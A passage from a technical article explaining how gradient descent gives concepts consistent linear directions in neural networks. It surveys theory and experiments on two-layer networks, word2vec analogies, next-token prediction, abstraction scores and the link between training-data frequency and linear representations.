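A target usually depends on several features, which are hard to learn in a single gradient step. In *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024) proved that one step can learn only one direction if the number of examples is proportional to the input dimension $d$. To learn several in one step, the number of examples must grow at least as fast as $d^2$. In 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, that means about a million examples instead of a thousand.

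Some targets produce no useful update at first. If the target in the worked example is the product $sc$ instead of $s$, the data have the same arrangement as the earlier French example, which no dot product could separate. The errors times the inputs are then $(1, 1)$, $(-1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, which add up to $(0, 0)$. The first update is zero because neither $s$ nor $c$ is correlated with the target on its own.

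A network can learn a product once it has learned one of the factors. Suppose the target is $s + sc$. In the first step the network learns $s$, as before. A ReLU neuron with a positive weight on $s$ is active only when $s = 1$, and on those inputs the remaining error $sc$ equals $c$. Multiplying this error by the input gives $c \times (1, c)$, which sums to $(0, 2)$ over the two values of $c$. Gradient descent therefore gives the neuron a weight on $c$ as well.

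Dandi and colleagues proved a general version of this. Over several steps, each with a fresh batch of examples proportional to $d$, a network can keep learning new directions as long as the target is linear in the new ones once the earlier ones are known. They call this the staircase property. The network can't learn directions without such a linear effect in any fixed number of these steps. In their simulations, a single step cut the error on the target $z_1 + z_1 z_2$ well below what random features achieved, but brought no such gain on $z_1 + z_2 z_3$. In both cases the step learned only the direction of $z_1$, which $z_2 z_3$ doesn't involve.

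These results assume that each step uses new data. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, worked out what the second step adds, with and without new data, when the network is as wide as the input is large. If the first two step sizes grow as $N^{\alpha_1}$ and $N^{\alpha_2}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons and both exponents are below ½, the number of new directions is

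$$\left\lfloor \frac{\alpha_2}{1/2 - \alpha_1} \right\rfloor,$$

up to a limit set by the nonlinearity. Exponents of 0.3 and 0.4 give two. If the exponents add up to less than ½, the formula gives zero, and two steps on the same data amount to one larger step.

Reusing the data helps because, after the first step, the network's output on those examples depends partly on their own targets. The second gradient then includes powers of the targets, which can have a linear part even if the targets have none. For instance, $z^3 - 3z$ is uncorrelated with $z$ for Gaussian inputs, but its cube is correlated with $z$. Moniri and Hassani simulated this target with 20,000 neurons and 40,000 examples. After the second step, the right direction appeared among the singular vectors of the weights when the batch was reused, but not when a fresh batch was used.

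Counting spikes in the weights can also undercount the spikes in the activations. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) points out that a gradient with one spike can produce activations with several, because the neurons apply a nonlinearity to their weighted inputs.

### Spikes that carry no feature

The remainders from imperfect cancellation can also build up. In the worked example, any remainder from $c$ would be a multiple of $a\,(0, 1)$, so the layer would write $c$ along the same direction it uses for $s$. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, analysed this effect in networks that train on one new example at a time. They split each neuron's reading vector into a part that can detect the target's features and a part that cannot. The irrelevant part of the input varies randomly from step to step, but the error signals have a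 shared pattern across the neurons, so the random contributions build up along the same few directions in activation space.

In a simulation with 1,000 input dimensions and 1,000 neurons, random weights have squared singular values of at most about 4, but after training, the largest one in the irrelevant part of the weights was about 63. When Demir and Doğan held the directions of the irrelevant parts fixed and trained everything else, the network made better predictions on new data. A direction that stands out in trained weights is therefore not always a feature, and it can make the network's predictions worse.

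All of these theorems concern two-layer networks and synthetic inputs, and most cover only the first step or two of training. They show that gradient descent produces directions in a nonlinear network, but the clearest theory of the order in which a longer training run produces them comes from linear networks.

### Why strong correlations come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network with two layers of weights that computes $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$. The input represents an item, such as a canary, and the output lists its properties, such as being able to fly. A single matrix could compute the same function, but this network learns very differently because its two matrices are multiplied together.

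If the step size is small, the network trains on many examples before its weights change much, so learning depends on the average of error times input. At the start, this average is the correlation between inputs and outputs. Like any matrix, the correlation matrix is a sum of outer products, and Saxe and colleagues call each product a *mode*. A mode pairs a pattern across items with a pattern across properties, and its singular value $s$ measures how strongly the two go together. In their example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode separates the animals from the plants and is associated with the ability to move. Weaker modes separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower.

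Suppose each layer has learned a mode with weight $w$, so that the network as a whole has learned it with strength $u = w^2$. The error that remains is $s - w^2$, and the gradient for one layer is this error times the weight of the other layer:

$$\tau \frac{dw}{dt} = w\,(s - w^2), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u),$$

where the constant $\tau$ sets the time scale. Starting from a small value $u_0$, the solution is

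$$u(t) = \frac{s\, e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's tiny weight. It speeds up as both weights grow, then levels off as $u$ approaches $s$ and the error approaches zero. The time a mode takes to form is roughly proportional to $1/s$, so the network learns stronger correlations first.

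A strong mode can be learned much earlier than a weak one. If one mode has $s = 4$ and another has $s = 1$, and both start at 0.001, the stronger mode is half learned at about $1.0\tau$, when the weaker one has reached less than 1% of its final strength. The weaker mode is half learned at about $3.5\tau$. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ were a single matrix, every mode would cover the same fraction of the distance to its final strength in the same time, with no initial delay. The worked example above behaved this way because its readout was fixed and only one layer was learning.

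Each learned mode has a direction in the hidden layer. The canary's activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by $\sqrt{u}$ and by the canary's position on that mode. On the animal–plant mode, the canary's position is positive and the oak's is negative. The directions are perpendicular to each other, but rotating them all together is consistent with the theory. The random starting weights determine which way they point, as they do for the readout vector.

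The exact solution requires small starting weights and uncorrelated inputs. Saxe and colleagues compared it with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network that learned about plants and animals. That network also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. This similarity is encouraging, but it does not prove that the solution holds for nonlinear networks.

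### Word vectors from Wikipedia

*Word2vec*, introduced in 2013, is a case with real text that researchers can nearly solve. It gives each word a vector by training on pairs of words. Training raises the dot product of two words' vectors when the words occur near each other in the text and lowers it when they are paired at random. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-p})$ for a real pair with dot product $p$ and $\log(1 + e^{p})$ for a random one.

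Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced these logarithms with an approximation that holds for small dot products, such as

$$\log(1 + e^{-p}) \approx \log 2 - \frac{p}{2} + \frac{p^2}{8}.$$

They also adjusted how much each pair of words counts, and used one vector per word where word2vec uses two. If the word vectors are the rows of a matrix $W$, the loss then becomes, apart from constants, the squared distance between $WW^\top$ and a fixed matrix $M^\star$. In the simplest case its entries are

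$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12 (P_{ij} + P_i P_j)},$$

where $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other. If the two words were independent, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_i P_j$ and the entry would be 0. Words that meet three times as often as that have an entry of 1, and words that never meet have −2.

The target of training is a table of word statistics, and the best word vectors with 200 dimensions capture the 200 strongest components of that table. Training from small random vectors learns the components one at a time, strongest first, and the learned strength of each grows along an S-shaped curve. The loss falls in steps as the vectors spread into one new dimension after another. Karkada and colleagues derive this result by discarding terms that become small. They expect this argument to be rigorous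 but have not shown that it is. Their measurements closely match the result.

They trained the model on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. To interpret each component, they listed the words whose vectors lay closest to it. For the first component, these were names such as "jones", "david" and "frank", which they read as biography. The second component had "government", "council" and "republic", which suggest government, and the third had "located", "adjacent" and "bay", which suggest geography. All three subjects are among the most common on Wikipedia. The tenth component was about war. By the hundredth, the nearest words were "doctor", "bar", "lives" and "disc", which have no obvious subject in common.

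The original word2vec, trained on the same text, learned much the same top components, although they mixed slightly as they formed. It scored 68.0% on a standard test of word analogies, compared with 65.1% for the approximation. Neither model had labels for biography or geography, and the loss depends only on which words occur together. These subjects became directions because they account for more of the co-occurrence statistics than anything else does.

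A more abstract concept usually doesn't have its own component. For example, the difference between the vectors for "went" and "going" is spread over a handful of the top components, several of which relate to history or change over time. These components form early in training, so the difference becomes clearer at first, while components added later mostly add noise. A direction for tense is therefore a combination of directions that formed at different times and for reasons broader than tense.

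### Why king − man + woman lands near queen

The best-known fact about word vectors is that

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} \approx \text{queen}.$$

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains linear analogies with a simple model of text. Each word is a list of attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and each attribute has the value $+1$ or $-1$. Each attribute independently affects which words occur together. The ratio of how often two words occur together to how often they would by chance is then a product with one factor per attribute.

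A logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j} = \sum_k \log P^{(k)}\big(\alpha_i^{(k)}, \alpha_j^{(k)}\big),$$

where $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ is the value of attribute $k$ for word $i$, and $P^{(k)}$ is that attribute's factor. The left-hand side is called the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the two words. With $d$ attributes, the sum gives a matrix with a rank of at most $d + 1$, and factoring it gives word vectors that consist of a constant vector plus a fixed vector for each attribute, added or subtracted according to its value. In other words, each attribute has a direction.

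The analogy follows by arithmetic. Write each word as (royal, female), so that "king" is $(1, -1)$, "man" is $(-1, -1)$ and "woman" is $(-1, 1)$. Then

$$(1, -1) - (-1, -1) + (-1, 1) = (1, 1),$$

which is "queen". Since the word vectors depend linearly on the attributes, the same sum holds for them. The independence assumption is what makes the step from male to female the same for royalty as for everyone else. Why a concept should keep its direction across contexts in a nonlinear network is a further question, which Yang, Saxe and Latham have studied.

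The model also explains why analogies between men and women survive when every co-occurrence of "king" with "queen", "man" with "woman" and so on is deleted. In the model each word has exactly one such partner, so with eight attributes the deletion changes one co-occurrence entry in 256. The gender direction comes from how the two words in a pair co-occur with all the others. When Korchinski and colleagues tried the deletion on Wikipedia statistics, analogy scores barely fell. In the model, analogies also survived when random noise was added to the co-occurrences and 85% of the words were removed at the same time.

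Without the logarithm, the factors stay multiplied together. If the attributes have weak and similar effects, the strongest components still correspond to single attributes, but weaker components correspond to products such as royal times female, which make the analogies less accurate as the vectors gain dimensions. The logarithm also gave better scores on Wikipedia. Plain PMI uses a logarithm too, yet Karkada and colleagues found that vectors from it solved only 8.4% of analogies. They attribute this to word pairs that hardly ever occur together, which dominate the fit because their logarithms are hugely negative. Korchinski and colleagues avoid the problem by adding 0.01 before taking the logarithm, and $M^\star$ avoids it because its entries can never go below −2.

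Real words are more complicated than lists of independent attributes. "Bank" has several meanings, and some attributes apply only within a category. The months need a different treatment, based on symmetry, because they repeat in a cycle.

### How well analogies work

Scores on analogy tests depend heavily on which analogies the test contains. GloVe's 75% score, mentioned earlier, came from the Google analogy test, which was the standard one for years. That test has 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar (*Embedding Words in Non-Vector Space with Unsupervised Graph Learning*, 2020), and 56.7% of the questions about meaning involve countries and capitals (*How to Query Language Models?*, 2021).

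*Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a broader test called BATS. It covers 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, divided evenly among inflections (such as plurals), word formation (such as prefixes), word meanings (such as opposites) and facts about the world. GloVe did much worse on BATS than on the smaller test, scoring 28.5%. Different research teams measured the two scores, so their set-ups may explain some of the gap, but a drop this large suggests that the choice of relations matters a great deal. Scores on BATS are highest for inflections among the four categories.

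Even a correct answer to an analogy question can be weak evidence for a direction. The usual scoring program excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers, so an answer can be marked correct even when the difference vector is so small that the sum lands closest to one of those words. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) raises a deeper problem. If the vectors for countries form one cluster and those for capitals another, the step from any country to any capital is roughly the same, whether or not the capital is the right one. The paper therefore uses a score that checks whether correct pairs are more consistent than shuffled pairs, with 0.5 as chance. Real relations score above chance, but those that involve facts or word meanings score only slightly above it. For these relations, much of the apparent direction from, say, each country to its own capital may be a general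 direction from countries to capitals.

### Next-token prediction

Language models train on whole passages instead of pairs of words, but their last layer follows the same rule of error times input. With $\lambda(x)$ again standing for the final residual stream and $\gamma(v)$ for the vector of token $v$, differentiating the next-token loss gives the update

$$\Delta \gamma(v) = \eta\, \big(\mathbb{1}[v \text{ came next}] - P(v \mid x)\big)\, \lambda(x),$$

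where the bracketed indicator is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. If "queen" came next and the model had given it a probability of 0.2, its vector moves by $0.8\,\eta\,\lambda(x)$. A wrong token with a probability of 0.3 moves by $-0.3\,\eta\,\lambda(x)$. Tokens that follow the same kinds of text keep receiving similar additions, so their vectors come to share directions.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, studied what these additions produce after long training. They take a table with a row for each token and a column for each context, with a 1 wherever the token ever follows the context in the training text and a 0 elsewhere, and subtract each column's average. Their analysis indicates that the token and context vectors end up close to a factorisation of this table, even though the model never builds it. In a small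 data set of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the table's strongest component separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis prove that, for a squared loss, components with larger singular values form sooner, in time inversely proportional to the singular value. They do this by showing that the problem is the one Saxe and colleagues had already solved. For the loss that language models use, they have only observed this pattern. A small two-layer transformer distinguished the animal contexts from the plant contexts by its 20th pass through the data, and it learned narrower groups, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and the 200th.

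In larger samples of stories and Wikipedia text, single components were mostly uninterpretable. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found clearer groups when they sorted words by whether they were positive or negative on each of the top five to seven components at once. One combination of signs picked out past-tense verbs, and others picked out months, numbers and proper names. The same method found meaningful groups among the token vectors of the language model GPT-2. The directions that gradient descent learns first therefore need not match human concepts one for one, and a concept may correspond to a region defined by several directions.

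The theory leaves out much of what makes a language model powerful. In the theory, training can set each context's vector freely, but in a transformer the layers have to compute that vector from the text. The theory also requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Real models have far fewer, so their token vectors cannot all have separate dimensions, and the analysis does not yet show which compromises result from training.

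## Why a concept keeps the same direction across contexts

A network could separate "king" from "queen" along one direction and "man" from "woman" along another. Suppose a layer gives the four words these activation vectors:

$$\text{queen} = (1, 1, 1), \quad \text{king} = (-1, 1, -1), \quad \text{woman} = (1, -1, -1), \quad \text{man} = (-1, -1, 1).$$

The step from "king" to "queen" is $(2, 0, 2)$ and the step from "man" to "woman" is $(2, 0, -2)$. Their dot product is 0, so the two steps are perpendicular. But the first coordinate is 1 for both female words and −1 for both male words, so a linear probe trained on all four words would classify them all correctly by gender. A probe trained only on "king" and "queen" would use the direction $(1, 0, 1)$ and give both "woman" and "man" a score of 0.

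The four points form a tetrahedron. In *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) compare this arrangement with a flat square, in which the two steps are parallel. A linear classifier does equally well on both, so good performance alone can't explain why the steps would be parallel.

Wang and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer that outputs each concept as a separate label, trained with a penalty for large weights. They prove that every choice of weights that minimizes the loss represents each concept along a single direction, whatever the context. The intuition is that the tetrahedron differs from the square only in its third coordinate, the product of the other two. No label depends on that product, so using weights to represent it raises the penalty without making the labels more accurate.

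The proof assumes that all combinations of labels are equally common, that the network has at least two hidden neurons per label, and that differences between inputs match the labels at least as strongly as they match anything else. It also applies only to the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not reach.

### A model of text with hidden concepts

A language model gets no labels for concepts such as gender or royalty. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) ask whether learning to predict the next token is enough to give such concepts consistent directions. In their model of text, each token stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts, so "queen" might stand for royal and female. A passage fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender.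 The probability of each next token depends only on the concepts the passage has fixed.

Their first theorem follows from the log-odds formula that Park and colleagues also use. Write $\Delta_1 = \gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ and $\Delta_2 = \gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ for the differences between token vectors. For a passage $x$ with final vector $\lambda(x)$, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are $\lambda(x) \cdot \Delta_1$, and those of "woman" against "man" are $\lambda(x) \cdot \Delta_2$. Suppose the model has learned the same log-odds $k$ of female against male for both pairs, in every passage that leaves gender open. Then

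$$\lambda(x) \cdot (\Delta_1 - \Delta_2) = k - k = 0$$

for all those passages. Whatever distinguishes $\Delta_1$ from $\Delta_2$ is perpendicular to every such $\lambda(x)$. Once we remove that part, the two differences are equal, and therefore parallel.

The condition holds if the concepts are independent, but it often fails in real text. If "king" is three times as common as "queen" while "man" and "woman" are equally common, the log-odds of the female word are about −1.1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. For concepts that depend on each other, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the differences lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

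### How gradient descent lines up the differences

Their second argument uses passages that do settle the gender. If a passage makes it clear that the next word refers to a woman, "king" should be far less likely than "queen", and "man" far less likely than "woman". Let $f_1$ be the final vector of a passage that fixes the gender as female, and $f_0$ that of a passage that fixes it as male. For each word pair, with difference $\Delta$, Jiang and colleagues study the loss

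$$e^{-\Delta \cdot f_1} + e^{\Delta \cdot f_0}.$$

Holding $f_1$ and $f_0$ fixed, gradient descent updates the difference by

$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta + \eta \left( e^{-\Delta \cdot f_1} f_1 - e^{\Delta \cdot f_0} f_0 \right).$$

Every word pair has the same $f_1$ and $f_0$, so every difference $\Delta$ grows by adding positive multiples of $f_1$ and $-f_0$. The differences never stop growing because the loss never reaches zero. By an earlier result about gradient descent, the direction of each $\Delta$ converges to the direction that separates $f_1$ from $f_0$ by the widest margin. Only one direction does this, so all the differences become parallel in the limit.

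The random starting values matter less as the differences grow. Suppose two differences start at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, with a cosine similarity of −1. If training adds 5 units along the first axis to both, they become $(5, 1)$ and $(5, -1)$, and their cosine similarity rises to 0.92. After 20 units in total, it is 0.995. Alignment slows toward the end because the exponentials shrink the steps as $\Delta$ gets longer.

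If training also changes the passage vectors, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the token differences also line up with the passage difference $f_1 - f_0$. Random vectors in many dimensions roughly meet this starting condition.

These theorems cover only the part of next-token prediction where passages fix one concept and nothing else. Jiang and colleagues argue that this part matters most for the directions because probabilities near zero require the largest differences. Their three-concept example shows that alignment can be incomplete. When the passages fixed only the first two concepts, the second concept's direction stayed the same if the third concept changed, but not if the first did. A concept's direction becomes independent of other concepts only when the training data contains varied combinations of them.

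To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated data from random networks of three to seven concepts and trained a model to predict the missing ones. The average cosine similarity between a concept's differences was between 0.97 and 0.997 for the token vectors, and at least 0.97 for the passage vectors and between the two sets. Random networks of concepts do not generally satisfy the log-odds condition, so these results support the explanation from gradient descent. The pattern held when they left out some combinations, and held reasonably well when they gave the model fewer dimensions than concepts.

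They then tested LLaMA-2. For each of four language pairs, they took the same sentences from books in both languages and averaged the differences between the sentences' final vectors. They compared these averages with 27 concept directions among the token vectors. The French–Spanish difference between sentences was more similar to the French–Spanish difference between words than to the directions for unrelated concepts. All the cosine similarities were lower than in the simulations. The directions for different concepts were nearly perpendicular, but so are random vectors with that many dimensions.

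### The abstraction score

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, treat the alignment as a quantity that changes during training. Their example has two concepts, shape and colour. Let $u_{\text{red}}$ be the average activation vector of red squares minus that of red circles, and $u_{\text{blue}}$ the same difference for blue shapes. The *abstraction score* of shape is their cosine similarity,

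$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}} \cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\|u_{\text{red}}\|\,\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}.$$

The score is 1 when the two differences point in exactly the same direction, as Jiang and colleagues prove they do in the limit, and −1 when they point in exactly opposite directions.

The score determines how well a probe transfers from one context to another. Take a probe that reads shape along $u_{\text{red}}$, and test it on blue shapes with its threshold reset to the midpoint between blue squares and blue circles. If the probe's readings on blue shapes are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, its error rate is approximately

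$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\|u_{\text{blue}}\|/2\sigma = 2$, the probe makes 2% errors at a score of 1, 16% at 0.5 and 50% at 0, which is no better than guessing.

To see what lowers the score, let $s$ be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and $c$ be 1 for red and −1 for blue. Any four class averages can be written as

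$$m + s\,d_S + c\,d_C + sc\,d_{SC}.$$

The last term is the *interaction*, the part that depends on the combination of shape and colour. It makes $u_{\text{red}} = 2(d_S + d_{SC})$ and $u_{\text{blue}} = 2(d_S - d_{SC})$. Yang and colleagues assume that the terms are perpendicular, and the score is then

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \nu}{1 + \nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\|d_{SC}\|^2}{\|d_S\|^2}.$$

So $\nu$ is the strength of the interaction relative to that of the concept. In the tetrahedron of royal and common words, the interaction and the concept are equally strong, so $\nu = 1$ and the score is 0.

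### What sets the final score

The same ratio can be computed for the inputs, $\nu_x$, and for the targets that the network has to output, $\nu_y$. For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove that the score ends at

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}.$$

With $\nu_x = 0.25$ and $\nu_y = 0.04$, the score is 0.60 in the inputs and 0.92 in the targets. The square root of $\nu_x\nu_y$ is 0.1, so the final score is $0.9/1.1 \approx 0.82$, which is between the other two scores. If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, the final score is 1. Separate labels for each concept have no interaction, so the law is consistent with the result of Wang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues point out that $\nu_y$ may not be negligible in next-token prediction, where nobody designs the targets.

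The law comes from how fast each term grows. Let $q$ be the strength of the shape term or of the interaction in the hidden layer, and $X$ and $Y$ the strengths of the same term in the inputs and targets. Yang and colleagues assume that the readout, the layer after the hidden one, is always at its best setting, and they penalise only its weights. They then get

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma X Y q}{(1 + \gamma q)^2},$$

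where a larger $\gamma$ means a weaker penalty. Late in training, when $\gamma q$ is large, this is close to $2XY/(\gamma q)$, and $q$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{XYt}$. The ratio of the interaction to the concept therefore settles at $\sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}$.

### Why the score can overshoot

Early in training, $q$ is small and grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $XY$. In the example, the rate is 100 times higher for shape than for the interaction, because $\nu_x \nu_y = 0.01$. Shape therefore forms long before the interaction, much as strong modes form before weak ones in the theory of Saxe and colleagues. Shape's growth slows once the network has mostly learned it, and the interaction starts to catch up.

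In the exact solution, when both terms start with $\gamma q = 0.001$, shape at first grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time.

| Time | Shape ($\gamma q$) | Interaction ($\gamma q$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.0011 | 0.998 |
| 79 | 10 | 0.0022 | 0.9996 |
| 5,200 | 100 | 7.5 | 0.86 |
| 502,000 | 1,000 | 98 | 0.82 |

The score overshoots whenever it starts below its final value and $\nu_x \nu_y$ is less than 1. Smaller starting weights lengthen the exponential phase, so the peak gets closer to 1. With very large starting weights, the score barely rises above its final value. The time the score spends near 1 grows without limit as the starting weights shrink. A training run of ordinary length might therefore end with a nearly perfect score that would have fallen if training had continued.

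### More layers

In a linear network with $L$ hidden layers, the last of them ends up with

$$\nu_\infty = \nu_x^{1/(L+1)}\, \nu_y^{L/(L+1)}.$$

Adding layers increases the targets' influence on the final score. In the example, the score rises from 0.82 with one hidden layer to 0.89 with four and 0.91 with nine, toward a limit of 0.92, the targets' score. If the targets had a lower score than the inputs, adding layers would lower the final score.

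Within one network, the score changes steadily from the inputs to the last hidden layer. With four hidden layers, it rises from 0.60 in the inputs to 0.70, 0.79, 0.85 and 0.89 in the successive hidden layers. The formula assumes that all layers amplify each term equally.

### What nonlinearities do

A nonlinearity can create an interaction. For example, two neurons might have inputs $s + c$ and $s - c$. Changing the shape from circle to square changes these inputs by $(2, 2)$ for both red and blue, so the score is 1. After ReLU, the first neuron responds only to red squares and the second only to blue squares, so the change is $(2, 0)$ for red and $(0, 2)$ for blue, and the score is 0.

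Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks, the nonlinearity multiplies the score by a factor between 0 and 1. Their proof covers leaky ReLU, a family that includes ReLU, and an S-shaped function called erf, and they conjecture that the result holds more widely. The hidden layer in the proof by Wang and colleagues avoids the loss because each of its ReLU neurons responds to only one concept.

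The nonlinearity also affects the result of training. Networks with a gentle erf function end up close to the linear law. With ReLU, the inputs matter more and the targets less. Under some simplifying assumptions, targets without interaction guarantee a score of 1 only if $\nu_x$ is at most 1, the same boundary as in the proof by Wang and colleagues. As $\nu_x$ grows beyond 1, the score falls towards −1. In a linear network, the same targets would give a score of 1 whatever the inputs.

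### Tests on trained networks

Yang and colleagues trained small ResNets, a type of convolutional network, on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres that varied in size, angle and background. In agreement with the theory, the highest score during training was lower when the starting weights were larger, the final score was higher in networks with more layers, and the final score rose from layer to layer within a network. A simpler convolutional network showed the overshoot, and its score levelled off well below 1.

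In large pretrained models, they tested only the effect of nonlinearities. They replaced the nonlinearity in one MLP layer with a function that leaves its input unchanged, ran the model again, and measured the score just after that layer. In DINOv3, an image model, the score for shape rose or stayed the same at every layer.

In the model Gemma 4 E2B, they made the change in the last block and measured the final residual stream for 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. The score rose for all 18, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. They also trained a probe on half the word pairs and tested it on the rest. Its average accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, and it fell for only one concept, French–Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%. The rise in the score is better evidence for the law than the change in accuracy, because each test has 80 words and the average gain is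 less than one more word classified correctly per concept.

A score of 0.207 is compatible with a probe reaching 94%, because the score compares single word pairs, whose differences include much besides language. If each difference consists of a shared direction and an unrelated remainder, the average of 40 differences has a cosine of about 0.96 with the shared direction. A concept can therefore have a consistent direction on average even though any one example is only loosely aligned with it.

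Some evidence suggests that directions depend more on context. For each concept, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) computed the direction that most promotes it in each of eight neutral contexts. These directions were nearly perpendicular across contexts in early layers, and their cosines stayed below 0.2 in later layers. A direction computed in one context kept only 10–40% of its alignment with the concept in another. These results can disagree with the abstraction score because the most effective direction also depends on how later layers respond, while the score compares activation vectors that the model itself produces. Still, they give reason to doubt that the best steering vector in one context is the best in another.

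### Frequency in the training data

Neither theory explains why some facts in the same language model have a consistent linear form and others do not. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that this is closely related to how often the training text mentions each fact.

They studied factual relations, such as the one from a country to its capital. For each relation they used eight examples to estimate a single linear map,

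$$o \approx W s + b,$$

from the vector $s$ of the subject in a middle layer to the vector $o$ from which the model predicts the answer. A map is more general than a direction, but it tests the same kind of consistency, because one $W$ and one $b$ have to work for every subject. To measure its quality, Merullo and colleagues used it to edit subjects. For example, they would change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model named the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of edits that succeed is the relation's *causality* score.

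"On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models" counted how often about 10,000 subjects and objects appeared together in the OLMo models' public training text. These counts had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, which measures how often an edit made with the linear map changes the model's answer to the intended object. The correlation was 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Relations averaged a causality above 0.9 once their subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. The stage of training made little difference, and a relation that was common enough usually had a good linear map even in early versions of the model.

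Rare relations could lack a consistent direction even when the model knew the facts. Stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. The model must be finding the answers another way, perhaps with different computations for different stars.

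The theory of Jiang and colleagues may explain why frequency and linearity are correlated. In that theory, the differences within pairs start out unrelated and line up only as training adds to them, so pairs with few updates would still have differences that are far from parallel. This explanation is a conjecture, and Merullo and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes linearity. Testing that would have required training new models on altered text, which was too expensive. For eight common-sense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation was only 0.42, possibly because co-occurrence is a poor measure of how often text expresses such a relation.

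### Last-layer proofs and middle-layer directions

Lee and colleagues' objection to the theorems of Park and colleagues also applies to those of Jiang and colleagues. Both sets of theorems rely on the token vectors, so they cover only the last layer, but the clearest directions tend to be in the middle layers. Probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end, and probes for times and places stop improving about halfway through the layers. *From Stories to Features* (2026), a study of 1,036 concept directions, also found that the middle layers were the most useful for both probing and steering.

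The claim that a concept keeps the same direction across contexts applies to one layer at a time. A direction found in the last layer cannot simply be reused in earlier layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracked concept directions through the group of layers in which each concept becomes easy to separate. The average cosine similarity between a concept's direction at the start of its group and its direction at the end was 0.285.

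In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the activation vectors from every layer on 32 tasks, such as sorting and grouping texts. In nearly every task, some earlier layer did better than the last one, and the average gain ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model. They suggest that middle layers have discarded low-level noise but kept most of the useful information, while the last layer can become too specialised in predicting the next token. This would explain why middle layers are more useful, but not why concepts are more often *linear* there.

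Yang and colleagues answer part of the objection. Their theory covers hidden layers and does not use the softmax or the token vectors, so it shows that training can align a concept's differences well before the output. It also gives a formula for the score at each layer.

But that formula cannot produce a peak in the middle. The score it predicts moves steadily from that of the inputs to that of the last hidden layer, so the highest value is always at one end. The rising scores in the ResNets and DINOv3 fit this, but the language-model results that Lee and colleagues describe do not. A peak would have to come from something the formula leaves out, such as nonlinearities in a deep network or late layers that specialise in predicting the next token. The Gemma test can't show whether there is a peak, because it measured only the final residual stream. Measuring the abstraction score at every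 layer of a language model, at several points in training, would test the theory where its prediction conflicts with existing evidence.

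## Directions compared with single neurons

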